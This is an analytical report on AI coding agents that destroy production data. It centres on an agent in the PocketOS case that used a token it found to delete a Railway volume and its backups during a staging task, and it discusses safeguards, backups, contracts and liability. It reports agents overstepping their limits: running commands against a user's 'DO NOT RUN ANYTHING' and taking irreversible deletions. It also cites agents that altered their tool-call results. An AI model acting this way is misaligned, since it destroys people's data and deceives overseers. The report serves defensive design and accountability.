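| Return production to an earlier version of the code | Usually not | Delay can prolong an outage |
| Delete a production volume or its backups | Yes | The loss may be permanent |
| Apply a plan that destroys a database | Yes, once for the exact plan | A person can judge the whole change together |
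| Create a token that can delete volumes | Yes | Later deletions might need no approval |

The third row reflects a drawback of adding checks everywhere. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, describes building a check to slow down AI agents' code changes. The check missed every real bug and then blocked the rollback during an outage. Meiklejohn restored the service by rolling back three releases directly in Railway.

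### A prompt for deleting a volume

A prompt that shows only the agent's command would look like this:

```
Allow this request?
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The person would have to look up the volume to make a real decision, and few people do that on their fiftieth prompt. A provider could send the following instead. The details are invented, but they fit the PocketOS case:

```
DELETE A PRODUCTION VOLUME?

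Environment:     production
Volume:          bookings-db, 4 GB, last written 20 seconds ago
Used by:         bookings database (running)
Also deleted:    all 7 backups of this volume
Can be undone:   no
Requested with:  token "domains", first use for a deletion
Agent's reason:  "fix credential mismatch in staging" (unverified)

[Refuse]   [Sign in to approve this deletion]
Expires in 10 minutes. If nobody answers, nothing happens.
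```

Everything in the approval request except the agent's reason should come from the provider's records, because an agent that has mistaken production for staging would repeat the mistake in its own description. Railway already holds many of the necessary facts. A customer who could not delete a detached volume found it through Railway's API and command-line tool, and listed its project, environment, name, size and attached service.

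If PocketOS's agent had sent the wrong volume's identifier, the first line would have exposed the error, because a staging task should not delete anything in production. If staging and production shared one database, the provider might have listed it under staging, and the time of the last write and the running service would have been the best warning that someone was using it. The line about backups matters in either case, because Crane learned only afterwards that the backups would be deleted too.

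An approval to delete a volume should cover only that volume and that request. The provider should require a new approval before the agent deletes a second volume. An agent that needs to delete many volumes can submit them as one list, so that the approver sees every name and size together and approves only that list.

In a company as small as PocketOS, the person who receives the approval prompt is probably the one who started the agent, and may also be sure that the work concerns staging. That person could read the prompt too quickly and approve the deletion, and then only a delay before it runs would leave time to notice the mistake.

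## Undoable deletion and independent backups

Whether a company can repair a mistaken deletion depends on the deletion's reversibility, meaning who can undo it, for how long, and what stays lost afterwards.

A cloud provider can sometimes undo a deletion that neither the customer nor the agent can. Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata) lost the course platform's database when an agent's command deleted it, and its automated snapshots disappeared from the AWS console too. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* warns customers that they can't recover such backups. But AWS's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see, and restored it. According to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*, support may be able to recover a database for up to six days after deletion.

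Recovery can also be incomplete. Microsoft lets customers recover a deleted key vault, which stores passwords and encryption keys, but this doesn't restore the list of who may use the vault.

### Deleting and erasing as separate permissions

A request to delete data usually does two things at once. It makes the data unavailable, and it erases it. The case for giving these powers to different principals has four premises:

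1. A principal with good reason to delete things will sometimes delete the wrong one.
2. The task rarely requires erasing the data at once.
3. If the provider hides the data instead, someone can notice the mistake and restore it.
4. The principal that made the mistake is badly placed to decide when to erase the data.

The incidents so far support the first premise. The second has exceptions, such as a legal duty to erase someone's records, but a repair like the one at PocketOS isn't one. If the agent there wanted a fresh database, a new empty volume would have been enough, with the old one hidden rather than deleted. The third premise is the weakest because it depends on someone noticing the deletion in time.

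The fourth matters most for agents. An agent that mistakes a production volume for a staging one will probably make the same mistake a minute later and permanently erase the volume it deleted. Separating the two permissions only adds a request if the agent holds both. The agent should therefore have at most permission to delete, while an administrator, or a timer that nobody can shorten, controls permanent erasure.

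In Microsoft's Azure Key Vault, deleting a secret hides it for 7 to 90 days. Erasing it sooner requires a second operation, called purging, which has its own permission. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview* says that even owners don't get the access policy permission to purge secrets by default. However, the owner of a subscription can generally delete and purge a whole vault, so an agent with the owner's credential can too. A customer can block purging by turning on purge protection, which Microsoft says nobody can override, including Microsoft itself.

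As a side effect of this division, nobody can reuse a deleted vault's name until the waiting period ends. An agent that tries to replace a vault under the same name will get an error, and purging the old vault will look like the obvious fix.

### Railway's 48 hours

Soft deletion hides data immediately but keeps it restorable for a set period. Railway introduced it for whole projects in March 2025 (*Changelog #0230*), and later for volumes deleted through the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288*, from 1 May 2026, announced the same 48-hour delay for the API request that PocketOS's agent had used. Abdelwahab added that Railway also delays deleting the volume's backups.

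Before the incident, Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, had explained how a delayed deletion runs:

1. The server records a deletion date 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
2. It waits for a signal or for the 48 hours to end.
3. If someone cancels, the server clears the date and prepares a change that restores the volume.
4. If nobody does, it detaches the volume from its services, tells the machine that holds the volume to destroy the data, and updates its own records.

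If a step fails, the server clears the deletion date and reports the fault.

The code that Abdelwahab published may also explain why the API had no delay. It deletes a volume immediately if the caller hasn't asked for a delay, or if the request lacks a user or the ID of a staged change. Staged changes come from the dashboard, so a bare API request could easily have lacked one. Abdelwahab did not say that this was the cause, but immediate deletion is a risky default either way. It would be safer for the server to delay every deletion unless a principal with the right to erase requests immediate deletion.

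The waiting step also accepts a signal that overrides the delay, and the article doesn't specify who can send it. If an ordinary token can, Railway has not really separated deleting from erasing.

Other actions caused the same loss without a delay. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after replacing a volume in May. The reply was that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" after a wipe. Around mid-2025, Railway told ebuka101 that it could not restore a deleted environment because the recovery window did not cover environments. Some providers offer no recovery window. Akamai's *Delete a volume*, for example, warns that the API request cannot be undone.

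Two days is also short. A volume deleted at 6 p.m. on Friday is permanently gone at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. Two days would have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane noticed within minutes, but a company might not miss a rarely used archive for weeks. Microsoft's default is 90 days for this reason. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* adds that a delay only works with an alert that reaches the owner even when the owner's systems are down.

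### Flags, versions, locks and keys

Many providers also offer deletion protection, a setting that makes them refuse to delete a resource while it is on. AWS turns it on by default for databases that customers create in its console. Anyone who may change the database's settings can turn it off again, so a credential with both permissions needs two requests instead of one:

```
aws rds modify-db-instance --db-instance-identifier bookings \
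    --no-deletion-protection
aws rds delete-db-instance --db-instance-identifier bookings \
    --skip-final-snapshot --delete-automated-backups
```

A script that sent the worst requests it could would send both requests, so the flag does not enforce a limit on that credential. It can still catch honest mistakes. If Grigorev's database had had the flag, `terraform destroy` would have failed, and the agent or Grigorev might have asked why. Grigorev has since turned it on, though he concedes that someone can remove it from the command line.

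The agent can't turn off the flag without permission to change the database's settings. But routine changes require the same permission, so it is often easier to withhold the right to delete.

AWS's file storage service, S3, offers stronger protections. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* explains that, with versioning on, an ordinary delete request only adds a marker on top of the file and keeps the old version. To erase a version, the request must specify that version. Customers can also lock versions for a set time, as AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes. AWS deletes encryption keys only after a waiting period, which the customer sets when scheduling the deletion.

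| Protection | Effect of a delete request | Who can still erase the data early |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion protection on a database | AWS refuses | Anyone who may change its settings and delete it |
| Versioning | Hides the file | Anyone who may delete a named version |
| Governance lock | Hides the file, keeps the version | Anyone with a special bypass permission |
| Compliance lock | Hides the file, keeps the version | Nobody, short of closing the AWS account |
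| Waiting period for a key | Disables the key for 7 to 30 days | Nobody can go below 7 days |

Undoing a deletion under versioning means removing the delete marker, which on AWS requires permission to delete versions. An agent with that permission can also erase files permanently, so it is better to have a person undo deletions. The governance lock is weaker in the AWS console than it looks, because the console sends a bypass request by default, and the deletion succeeds if the person clicking "delete" has the bypass permission.

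Encryption keys need their own protection because deleting a key makes everything encrypted under it unreadable. If a company encrypts its database and backups with the same key, deleting that key can make both unreadable. During the waiting period before deletion, the key is disabled but recoverable, so programs that still need it should fail while someone can still cancel the deletion. Some programs will keep running for a while on keys they have already unlocked, and the company may not notice the problem until they restart.

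### What makes a backup independent

A backup is independent if the credential that can destroy the original cannot destroy the backup, either directly or through anything else the credential can reach.

PocketOS's volume backups failed this test because they disappeared along with the volume. Railway's *Backups* describes them as snapshots that share unchanged data with the volume, so customers pay only for the part that differs. They are cheap and useful after a bad migration, but no use once the volume is gone. Months before the incident, the customer tlonny raised this risk in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, because they often wiped test volumes and feared doing the same in production by mistake. Another user replied that protecting the backups did not seem possible.

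Railway's offsite copies passed this test because the customer's token could not reach them. But customers could not reach them either. When nouvic (2026) asked the support forum about a loss a few days after PocketOS's, in *Production PostgreSQL data loss, need recovery assistance*, the reply was that Railway offers no infrastructure-level snapshots. Such copies may help a company recover, but it can't plan around them.

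AWS lets customers keep a database's automated backups when they delete the database. However, AWS's *Retaining automated backups* describes a separate request that deletes the retained backups, so they are independent only of credentials that lack permission to make that request.

Even a copy that a company makes for safety can fail to be independent. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends a scheduled job that exports the database every night to a storage bucket, and says that only such offsite exports survive the deletion of a volume or project. But it tells users to create the bucket in the same project and put the bucket's keys in the job's settings. An agent with an account token like the one PocketOS's agent found could read those settings and use the keys to delete the exports. The keys allow deletion, since the guide suggests using them to clear out old exports.

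Moving the bucket to another provider doesn't fix this if the same kind of key stays in Railway. The company could use a key that can add files but not erase or overwrite them. Or it could run the backup job outside Railway with a read-only database password, so nothing stored at Railway gives access to the backups.

A second provider also protects against the first one's mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion fund. Copies in another Google region did not help, but a backup with a different company did. In May 2026, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account and took Railway offline, so a customer could not have reached any copy kept only on Railway.

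### How much data a backup saves

After a deletion, a company loses everything that changed since its last usable backup. If it makes a backup every *I* hours and the deletion comes at a random moment, it loses up to *I* hours of data, and *I*/2 on average. Suppose a rental company takes 240 bookings a day, spread evenly:

| Backup interval | Worst loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 10 bookings | 5 bookings |
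| Daily | 240 bookings | 120 bookings |
| Quarterly (90 days) | 21,600 bookings | 10,800 bookings |

The only other copy of PocketOS's data was three months old, which is close to the worst case for a quarterly backup. If the latest backup is unusable, the worst-case loss doubles because the company has to restore the previous one, which is one interval older.

GitLab, which hosts software projects, had this kind of loss in 2017, without any AI involved, when an engineer deleted the database's files on the wrong server. *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (GitLab, 2017) reports that the company lost all changes made between 17:20 and midnight, affecting about 5,000 projects. Scheduled snapshots ran only every 24 hours, but GitLab (2017) reported during the outage that the same engineer had happened to take one by hand about six hours earlier. Without it, the company might have lost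 up to a full day of changes, affecting roughly 18,000 projects at the same rate.

During the outage, the engineer also could not work out where the regular backups were. Restoring a backup as a test, before anyone needs it, helps avoid such surprises. Railway's guide suggests restoring an export into a scratch database, comparing the number of rows with production, and recording how long the restore took and how old the export was. The guide puts the scratch database on the production server and deletes it afterwards. A separate server would be safer if an agent does this, because one wrong name on the production server would delete the live database.

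One recovery test doesn't cover every kind of failure. The University of Cambridge tells its technical teams that undoing an everyday mistake and recovering from the loss of a whole system can take very different lengths of time and lose different amounts of data.

An untested backup can give false assurance, as a Railway customer found in 2026. *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* (mycal2) describes how a company that runs a website for dental practices found its production database empty. It had daily backups from April, each about 1.1 GB, and tried to restore one. Each attempt created a new volume that never attached to the database and disappeared after about 20 minutes. Railway traced this to a bug in its restore process and said on 20 June that the backups were intact.

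Five days later, Railway told the company that the rows had vanished before the oldest backup, so every backup held an empty database. Railway then rebuilt most of the records from deleted data that was still on the disk. The size of the backups didn't reveal the bug or the missing rows, but a test restore in April would have revealed both.

### Overwritten rows, late discoveries and sent messages

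Soft deletion protects a volume or a file, but an agent can destroy the data inside a volume without deleting the volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a Railway customer lost every table in a production database to one SQL command and asked for the same help PocketOS had received with its recovery. The reply was that Railway's safeguards cover deletions of infrastructure, whereas here the volume was intact and the database had correctly executed the command.

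In July, Railway's own agent caused a similar loss. *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (denseflux, 2026) reports that the user had asked the agent to install LiteLLM beside a live application. The agent connected LiteLLM to the production database instead of a new one, which overwrote the data. Railway did not offer to restore the data, and its backups were available only on a more expensive plan.

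Point-in-time recovery covers such cases. The database server continuously saves a log of its changes, and the provider can replay the log up to the minute before the mistake. Railway replays it into a second database beside the first, so the customer can copy back only the damaged rows and keep everything added since. Customers can go back about four weeks, but not to before they turned the feature on.

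The longer damage goes unnoticed, the harder it is to repair. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent's faulty script corrupts customer records and someone notices after 10 days, every daily backup contains the damage, and the newest clean copy is a weekly one between 10 and 17 days old. After 40 days, it is a monthly one between 40 and 70 days old, and after 90 days, no clean copy is left. The NCSC also recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number. If a system kept only the ten newest backups, an agent stuck in a loop could replace them all with copies of an empty database.

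Backups cannot recall an email or reverse a payment. Crane expected matching Stripe's records to PocketOS's restored database to take weeks. Restoring can also add new errors, because an application whose database is restored to a point before it sent a batch of confirmations may send them again. PocketOS would also have had to merge any bookings made on the old copy over the weekend into the recovered database. The closest equivalent to soft deletion for messages and payments is to hold them in a queue for a few minutes before they go out.

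### What undo costs

Backup storage is cheap for a small company. At Railway's price of $0.015 per GB a month, keeping thirty daily exports of a 4 GB database costs about $1.80 a month. The same schedule for a 10 TB database costs about $4,500 a month, plus data transfer charges. AWS bills every old version of a file at the normal rate, so versioning can become expensive for files that change often.

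Keeping deleted data can also conflict with data protection laws such as the EU's, which give people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A company that puts a seven-year compliance lock on a backup can't remove one former customer's data from it without closing its AWS account. Shorter locks reduce the problem. A company can also encrypt each customer's records with a separate key and delete only that key, although on AWS this takes at least a week and makes a mistaken erasure permanent in every copy. Either way, it needs a list of the people whose data it has erased, so that restoring an old backup doesn't bring that data back.

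Soft deletion can also confuse users. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon) describes a Railway customer who deleted an old volume and received a message that it was gone, but still saw it in the list. Thinking the deletion had failed, the customer tried four more ways, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting the service. The first request had worked, and the volume was in its 48-hour retention period. The customer suggested the message say "queued for deletion — retained for 48h".

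An agent could make the same mistake with worse results. If it believes that an ordinary deletion has failed, it may look for a more powerful command, such as one that wipes the volume or deletes the whole project. A clear reply from the API would cost the provider almost nothing:

```
status:     scheduled, not yet erased
erases at:  Sunday 26 April, 18:00 UTC
to cancel:  use the link sent to the account's administrators
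retrying:   has no effect
```

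## What contracts and the law say about lost data

If nobody can restore deleted data, or restoring it takes a weekend, somebody has to bear the cost. Different parties may have caused the loss, had a duty to prevent it, and be liable for it, meaning legally bound to pay. At PocketOS, an agent's request caused the deletion, but a program can't owe anyone a duty or pay for the loss. PocketOS may have had a duty to its rental firms to keep their bookings safe, even though no person there sent the request. An insurer can be liable for a loss that it neither caused nor had a duty to prevent.

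At present, a business whose agent deletes its data usually bears most of the loss. Its contracts make it responsible for protecting the data and sharply limit what the other parties must pay.

### The shared responsibility model

Cloud providers and their customers divide the work of protecting systems under a shared responsibility model. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, hardware, networks and the software that runs its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, and what that includes depends on the service. A company that rents a bare server must update the operating system and configure the firewall. With a storage service such as S3, AWS runs the operating system and platform, but the customer still manages its data and sets the permissions.

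Under this division, AWS and the customer each configure their own part of the system, and a token like the one in PocketOS's file is the customer's responsibility. AWS's description of the division does not mention backups, but AWS (2026) makes them the customer's responsibility in its customer agreement.

The shared responsibility model doesn't specify who must make a deletion request hard to misuse or who pays for the loss. Railway's old API endpoint had no delay before deletion, and only Railway could add one, so the provider would be responsible for that weakness if it counts as a security failing at all. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) argues that the model divides duties by layers of infrastructure, while agents spread authority across a chain of AI models, platforms, clouds and customers.

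### What the contracts provide

Five agreements show what a customer can expect: the AWS agreement, Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and two from Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Anysphere has a *Master Services Agreement* for businesses and *Terms of Service* for users without such an agreement. The last column assumes that the customer has paid the relevant company $100 a month for at least a year.

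| Agreement | Customer's responsibilities | Losses excluded | Liability cap | Most a customer could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | All activity in the account, unless AWS's breach caused it; backups | Value of the customer's content, lost profits | 12 months' fees for the service at fault | $1,200 |
| Railway, enterprise | All use of its access; backups | Loss or recovery of data, lost revenue | 12 months' fees | $1,200 |
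| Anysphere, business | All risks of running code automatically; backups | Lost data, revenue or profits, direct or indirect | 12 months' fees | $1,200 |
| Anysphere, standard | All risks of running code automatically | Indirect losses | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $600 |
| Anthropic, commercial | All activity in the account; checking outputs | Indirect losses, including lost data | 12 months' fees | $1,200 |

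These amounts are maximums, and the customer must first prove a loss that the agreement does not exclude. Most losses from a deletion, such as the data itself and lost business, are excluded. Even without the exclusions, forty hours of reconstructing bookings at $50 an hour would cost $2,000, more than any of the five would pay.

The AWS cap can be lower than the table suggests because it is based only on fees for the service at fault. If $60 of the $100 monthly bill is for a database and that service causes the loss, the cap is $720. New customers also have less protection, since after two months at $100 the cap would be $200 under every agreement in the table.

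Given its size, PocketOS is probably covered by Railway's ordinary terms, not the enterprise agreement. Railway's summary of its *Terms of Service* lists caps on damages but gives no amount. Companies also revise their terms, so a dispute over the April deletion could depend on an earlier version.

Most of these clauses do not mention AI agents, but they are broad enough to cover them. AWS makes customers responsible for activity in their accounts whether or not they authorised it, which would include an agent using a token it had found. Vercel, another hosting company, addresses agents directly in its *Updates to Legal Terms* (2026). Since June, Vercel customers have been responsible for what an outside tool does if they give it access to their account, for example by handing over an API key. They are also responsible for what Vercel's own AI features do on their behalf. Under Vercel's terms,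 a customer whose agent found a key by itself could argue that it never gave the agent access. AWS's wording rules out that argument.

Anysphere's clause on automatic execution makes a customer "solely responsible" for the effects, including data loss, when the customer turns on a feature that runs code without manual review. The clause would not apply to a customer who approved each command by hand, but both of Anysphere's agreements also make customers responsible for evaluating the risks of the agent's suggestions.

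The customer may also have to pay the provider. If a rental firm sued AWS over data deleted from its software supplier's account, the supplier would have to cover AWS's losses from the claim. Railway's enterprise agreement imposes a similar duty on customers for claims that result from their negligence. The liability caps do not apply to these duties, so a small customer could owe far more than it could recover from the provider.

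### Breach of contract

To sue for breach of contract, a customer has to identify a promise that the company broke. Anysphere promises business customers that Cursor will "perform substantially in accordance with the Documentation", but gives no such warranty to users on the standard terms. If the documentation stated that Cursor would hold every destructive command for approval, and Cursor ran one without approval, a business customer would have a good argument that Anysphere broke this promise.

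Railway appears to have broken its documentation's promise of 48 hours to recover a deleted volume, because the API deleted PocketOS's volume at once. But Railway's enterprise agreement provides the service "as is", and Railway could argue that the documentation describes the product without guaranteeing it. Railway also restored the data, so PocketOS's remaining losses were mainly the disrupted weekend and the reconstruction work. The agreement excludes damages for lost revenue, lost goodwill and the interruption or recovery of data.

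A customer could recover more by proving gross negligence. Under Railway's enterprise agreement, neither the liability cap nor the exclusion of certain losses would then apply. Under Anysphere's business agreement, gross negligence removes the cap but not the exclusion for lost data. Anthropic's terms make no exception for gross negligence, although they apply only as far as the law allows.

Gross negligence is much harder to prove than ordinary carelessness. California law, which governs Railway's enterprise agreement, defines it as a lack of even slight care or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions, which shows that a delay was practical. But Akamai's API also deletes volumes permanently, so it would be hard to call Railway's old endpoint an extreme departure from normal practice.

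### Negligence and purely financial loss

A claimant can sue for negligence without a contract, but must show that the other party owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the damage. The main obstacle is that courts often refuse to compensate purely financial loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property.

The California Supreme Court applied this limit in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued for the income they lost. The court rejected their negligence claims because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A car rental firm that loses bookings because its software supplier's database is gone faces much the same difficulty in suing the infrastructure provider.

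There is an exception for some special relationships. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the same court let a restaurant sue a contractor for slow renovation work, although the contractor's agreement was with the landlord. The contractor knew whose business the delay would harm. Railway probably did not know which rental firms depended on PocketOS, so the firms' claim would be weaker.

If the claimant has a contract with the defendant, courts usually hold the claimant to its terms. The claimant could try to avoid the limit on recovering financial loss by arguing that deleted data is damaged property. The law on this is unsettled, and US courts have disagreed in insurance disputes.

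A customer that used Claude only through Cursor may have no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic's liability cap would then not apply, and the cap in the business agreement with Anysphere, which makes Cursor, protects only Anysphere and its affiliates. To recover damages from Anthropic, the customer would still have to overcome the legal limit on claims for financial loss and show that Anthropic, rather than Cursor or the customer itself, failed to take reasonable care.

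A company's share of the fault also reduces its award. Suppose a company loses $100,000 and a court finds it 60% at fault for leaving an account-wide token in a file. It could recover $40,000 in California, before any contractual limits. In Texas, whose law governs Anysphere's agreements, a claimant more than 50% at fault recovers nothing.

### Misleading claims about safety features

A customer may have a separate claim if a company misrepresented its product's safeguards. General praise such as "safe" or "reliable" is usually too vague to support one. The customer needs a specific false statement, evidence of having relied on it, and a resulting loss. Railway's statement about the 48-hour window is specific enough to test, but PocketOS would still have to show that it relied on the window, for example by deciding against a second backup.

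In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, but customers cannot sue under the law that gives it this power. California's unfair competition law allows private suits but generally limits the remedies to court orders and the return of money paid, so a customer might get back its subscription fees but not the value of its data.

Texas law may help small companies more. Its Deceptive Trade Practices Act lets a business with assets under $25 million sue for financial losses caused by a misleading statement. A customer can generally waive the Act's protection only in writing and with its own lawyer's advice, which rarely happens when someone clicks "accept". But Texas courts have enforced some liability caps in cases under the Act, so it might not override Anysphere's cap. Anysphere's agreements also require customers to bring claims within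 two years of the event under state law and within one year under federal law.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if it was not negligent, and cannot exclude that liability by contract.

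The directive allows compensation for destroyed or corrupted data only if the data is "not used for professional purposes". Its introductory text also excludes data used partly for work. Only natural persons can claim, which also rules out companies. PocketOS therefore could not have claimed for its rental firms' lost booking data, even if it had been an EU company and the incident had happened after the directive took effect.

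Suppose instead that a defective agent deletes a family's only copies of its photographs. The family could claim for material loss, such as the cost of recovering the files. If it had a backup it could restore for free, it might have no such loss. A self-employed consultant who lost a contact list of both friends and clients could not claim for it, because the list was used partly for work.

The directive does not replace ordinary contract and negligence law, so EU companies keep whatever claims their national law gives them.

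### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. In a California case like PocketOS's, this would apply to the model developer, the tool builder and the customer that ran the agent, so PocketOS could not use this defence if a rental firm sued it.

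AB 316 does not make any of them automatically liable. A defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault. For example, Cursor could point to the customer's token, and the customer could point to Railway's lack of a delay. The law also does not remove liability caps, and it may not apply to a dispute that Anysphere's terms require a Texas court to decide under Texas law.

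The law barely affects an infrastructure provider that only receives an agent's request, because the provider has not developed, modified or used the agent. The provider's usual defence, that the request carried a valid credential, does not depend on the agent's autonomy.

### No decided case on deleted data

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public lawsuit, settlement or regulator's decision over data deleted by an AI agent, so it is uncertain how courts would apply these rules to such a loss.

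The closest litigation concerns a July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack in a California state court, alleging that the company failed to rein in hundreds of agents it knew were out of control. In November, Farrell (2026) reported a suit over the same incident in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*, which may be the same case. A ruling could clarify a model developer's duty to control agents it runs itself, but it would be less relevant to a customer that gives an agent access to its own database.

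The small amounts available may explain the lack of cases. Few companies would pay a lawyer to pursue $1,200, and Anthropic's terms require arbitration, which is usually private. Some disputes also end informally. After an agent from Replit, another coding tool, deleted a customer's production database in 2025, Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that the promise was only goodwill.

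### What ordinary insurance covers

A company can insure against some of these losses, but general liability insurance is a poor fit. It mainly covers injuries and damage to other people's physical property, and standard US policies exclude electronic data. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, also introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

Cyber insurance is more useful because it often pays to restore data and replaces some income lost during an outage. Many policies pay only after a security failure, such as a break-in. An insurer might dispute a claim like PocketOS's because the company started the agent itself and the token was genuine. A policy that also covers accidental deletion or system failure would fit better. Cover for lost income usually starts after a waiting period of several hours, but PocketOS was without its current data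 for more than a day.

If rental firms had claimed compensation from PocketOS, technology errors and omissions insurance might have covered the claims. This insurance pays when a company's mistake in providing software or services causes its customers financial loss. It would not normally pay for PocketOS's own reconstruction work.

### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues proposed a different arrangement in October 2026. Under verifiable agent insurance, the company that provides an agent makes specific promises about its behaviour and sets aside money in advance to pay users if the agent breaks them. One promise might be that the agent will never take a destructive action without permission. It works as follows:

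1. The provider writes the promise as a rule that a program can check, sets a payout and deposits a reserve. A program on a blockchain (a shared record that nobody can secretly change) holds the money.
2. As the agent works, software records its tool calls and any permissions. After each one, it sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so later changes are detectable.
3. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and pays a deposit.
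4. The provider has three days to hand the full record to an independent verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and checks the rule.
5. If the agent broke the rule, or the provider does not supply a matching record, the user receives the payout and gets the deposit back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the deposit.

In disputes over agents, the provider often holds the logs that a customer needs as evidence, and the signed records address this weakness. Agents may also tamper with records. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which found that agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

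On three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The detection rate rose to 79.8% when Hua and colleagues changed the agents' software to record permissions and other relevant facts in a structured form. The false positive rate rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. At that rate, a dishonest user who filed claims at random on sessions without violations would win about 7 in 100. If the deposit were less than about 8% of the payout, such claims would make money on average.

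Despite its name, the arrangement is more like a guarantee than ordinary insurance, because each provider backs its own promises and the risk isn't spread across companies. In one of the paper's examples, the provider has a reserve of 1 ether (a cryptocurrency) and pays 0.1 ether per violation. Ten successful claims would empty the reserve, and later claimants would have to wait for new deposits. A faulty update that affected many customers on the same day could easily lead to that many claims.

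The payout is also fixed in advance, regardless of the user's loss. If Cursor had promised that its agent would not delete anything without permission, PocketOS might have been paid within days, without suing, but only if the rule could detect a volume deletion inside a web request. If PocketOS had let all commands run automatically, the record might also have shown that the agent had permission. Even a successful claim would not have restored the lost bookings.

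Other incidents would have been harder to cover. Grigorev had asked the agent to delete duplicate resources, and it then destroyed the course platform, so a simple rule might have treated the deletion as authorised. The developer who lost a Supabase database had let the agent run commands on its own, and the command that emptied the tables was supposed to compare two schemas. A rule limited to commands with names such as "delete" or "destroy" would not have applied to it.

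## How responsibility should be divided

Contracts and statutes leave the customer with most of the losses from a deletion. The parties to the PocketOS dispute disagreed sharply about whether the customer should bear them, who should have supplied the missing safeguards, and who was to blame once the data was gone.

### Who blamed whom at PocketOS

Crane called the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup-architecture failure, and did not list his own company, PocketOS. He pointed out that Cursor documented "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop an agent from altering or destroying production, and marketed its Plan Mode as read-only until a person approves the plan. He also said a Cursor employee had acknowledged a "critical bug" in Plan Mode in December 2025, after an agent ran commands for a user who had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". PocketOS had paid for Anthropic's flagship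 model and written safety rules for the project, so Crane thought no vendor could tell him he should have used a better model.

This case against Cursor is incomplete because Crane did not say whether PocketOS had turned the guardrails on, was using Plan Mode, or had let the agent run commands without approval. If the protections were on, Cursor sold something that did not work; otherwise, the complaint is only that Cursor let a customer work without them.

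Crane thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, because its broad tokens, immediate deletion and backups stored with the data affected every customer. He also pointed out that on 23 April, the day before the deletion, Railway had promoted its server for connecting AI agents.

In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Leib (2026) reports that Railway's Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Abdelwahab, also speaking for Railway, defended the API for honouring an authenticated request but conceded that the token page was unclear. Railway changed the API within days, which shows that it could have prevented the loss, though the change was not an admission of legal fault. Crane also softened once he had his data back. He praised Cooper for acting fast, and Leib describes him as still "bullish" on AI.

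Other commentators blame the customer more. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, traces the failure to the agent's production-level access, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames a decision to give an agent access to production code. Neither fits Crane's account, in which the agent found the token itself. AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* lists him as the "deployer", which describes his role without finding him at fault.

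PocketOS is more fairly criticised for keeping an account-wide token in a file the agent could read and for having no separate copy of its data less than three months old. Crane says in his defence that Railway never warned him what the token could do. His defence on backups is weaker, because the documentation he now quotes when telling Railway's customers not to keep volume backups as their only copy was also available to him.

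Neither Cursor nor Anthropic seems to have responded publicly, and Anthropic had not replied to Live Science when its article appeared. Crane left the question of the model developer's responsibility for a later post.

### Control

Four principles lie behind most of these accusations. The complaint that PocketOS should have guarded its token, for example, appeals to control:

1. It is unfair to blame a party for something it could not have changed.
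2. Each party could change some parts of the system and not others.
3. Each party is therefore responsible for failures in the parts it could change.

Railway controlled five of the eleven points at which the PocketOS chain of events could have broken, PocketOS controlled four, and Cursor controlled one. The remaining point was whether the agent would report the credential mismatch and wait, which depended on both Anthropic's training and Cursor's instructions.

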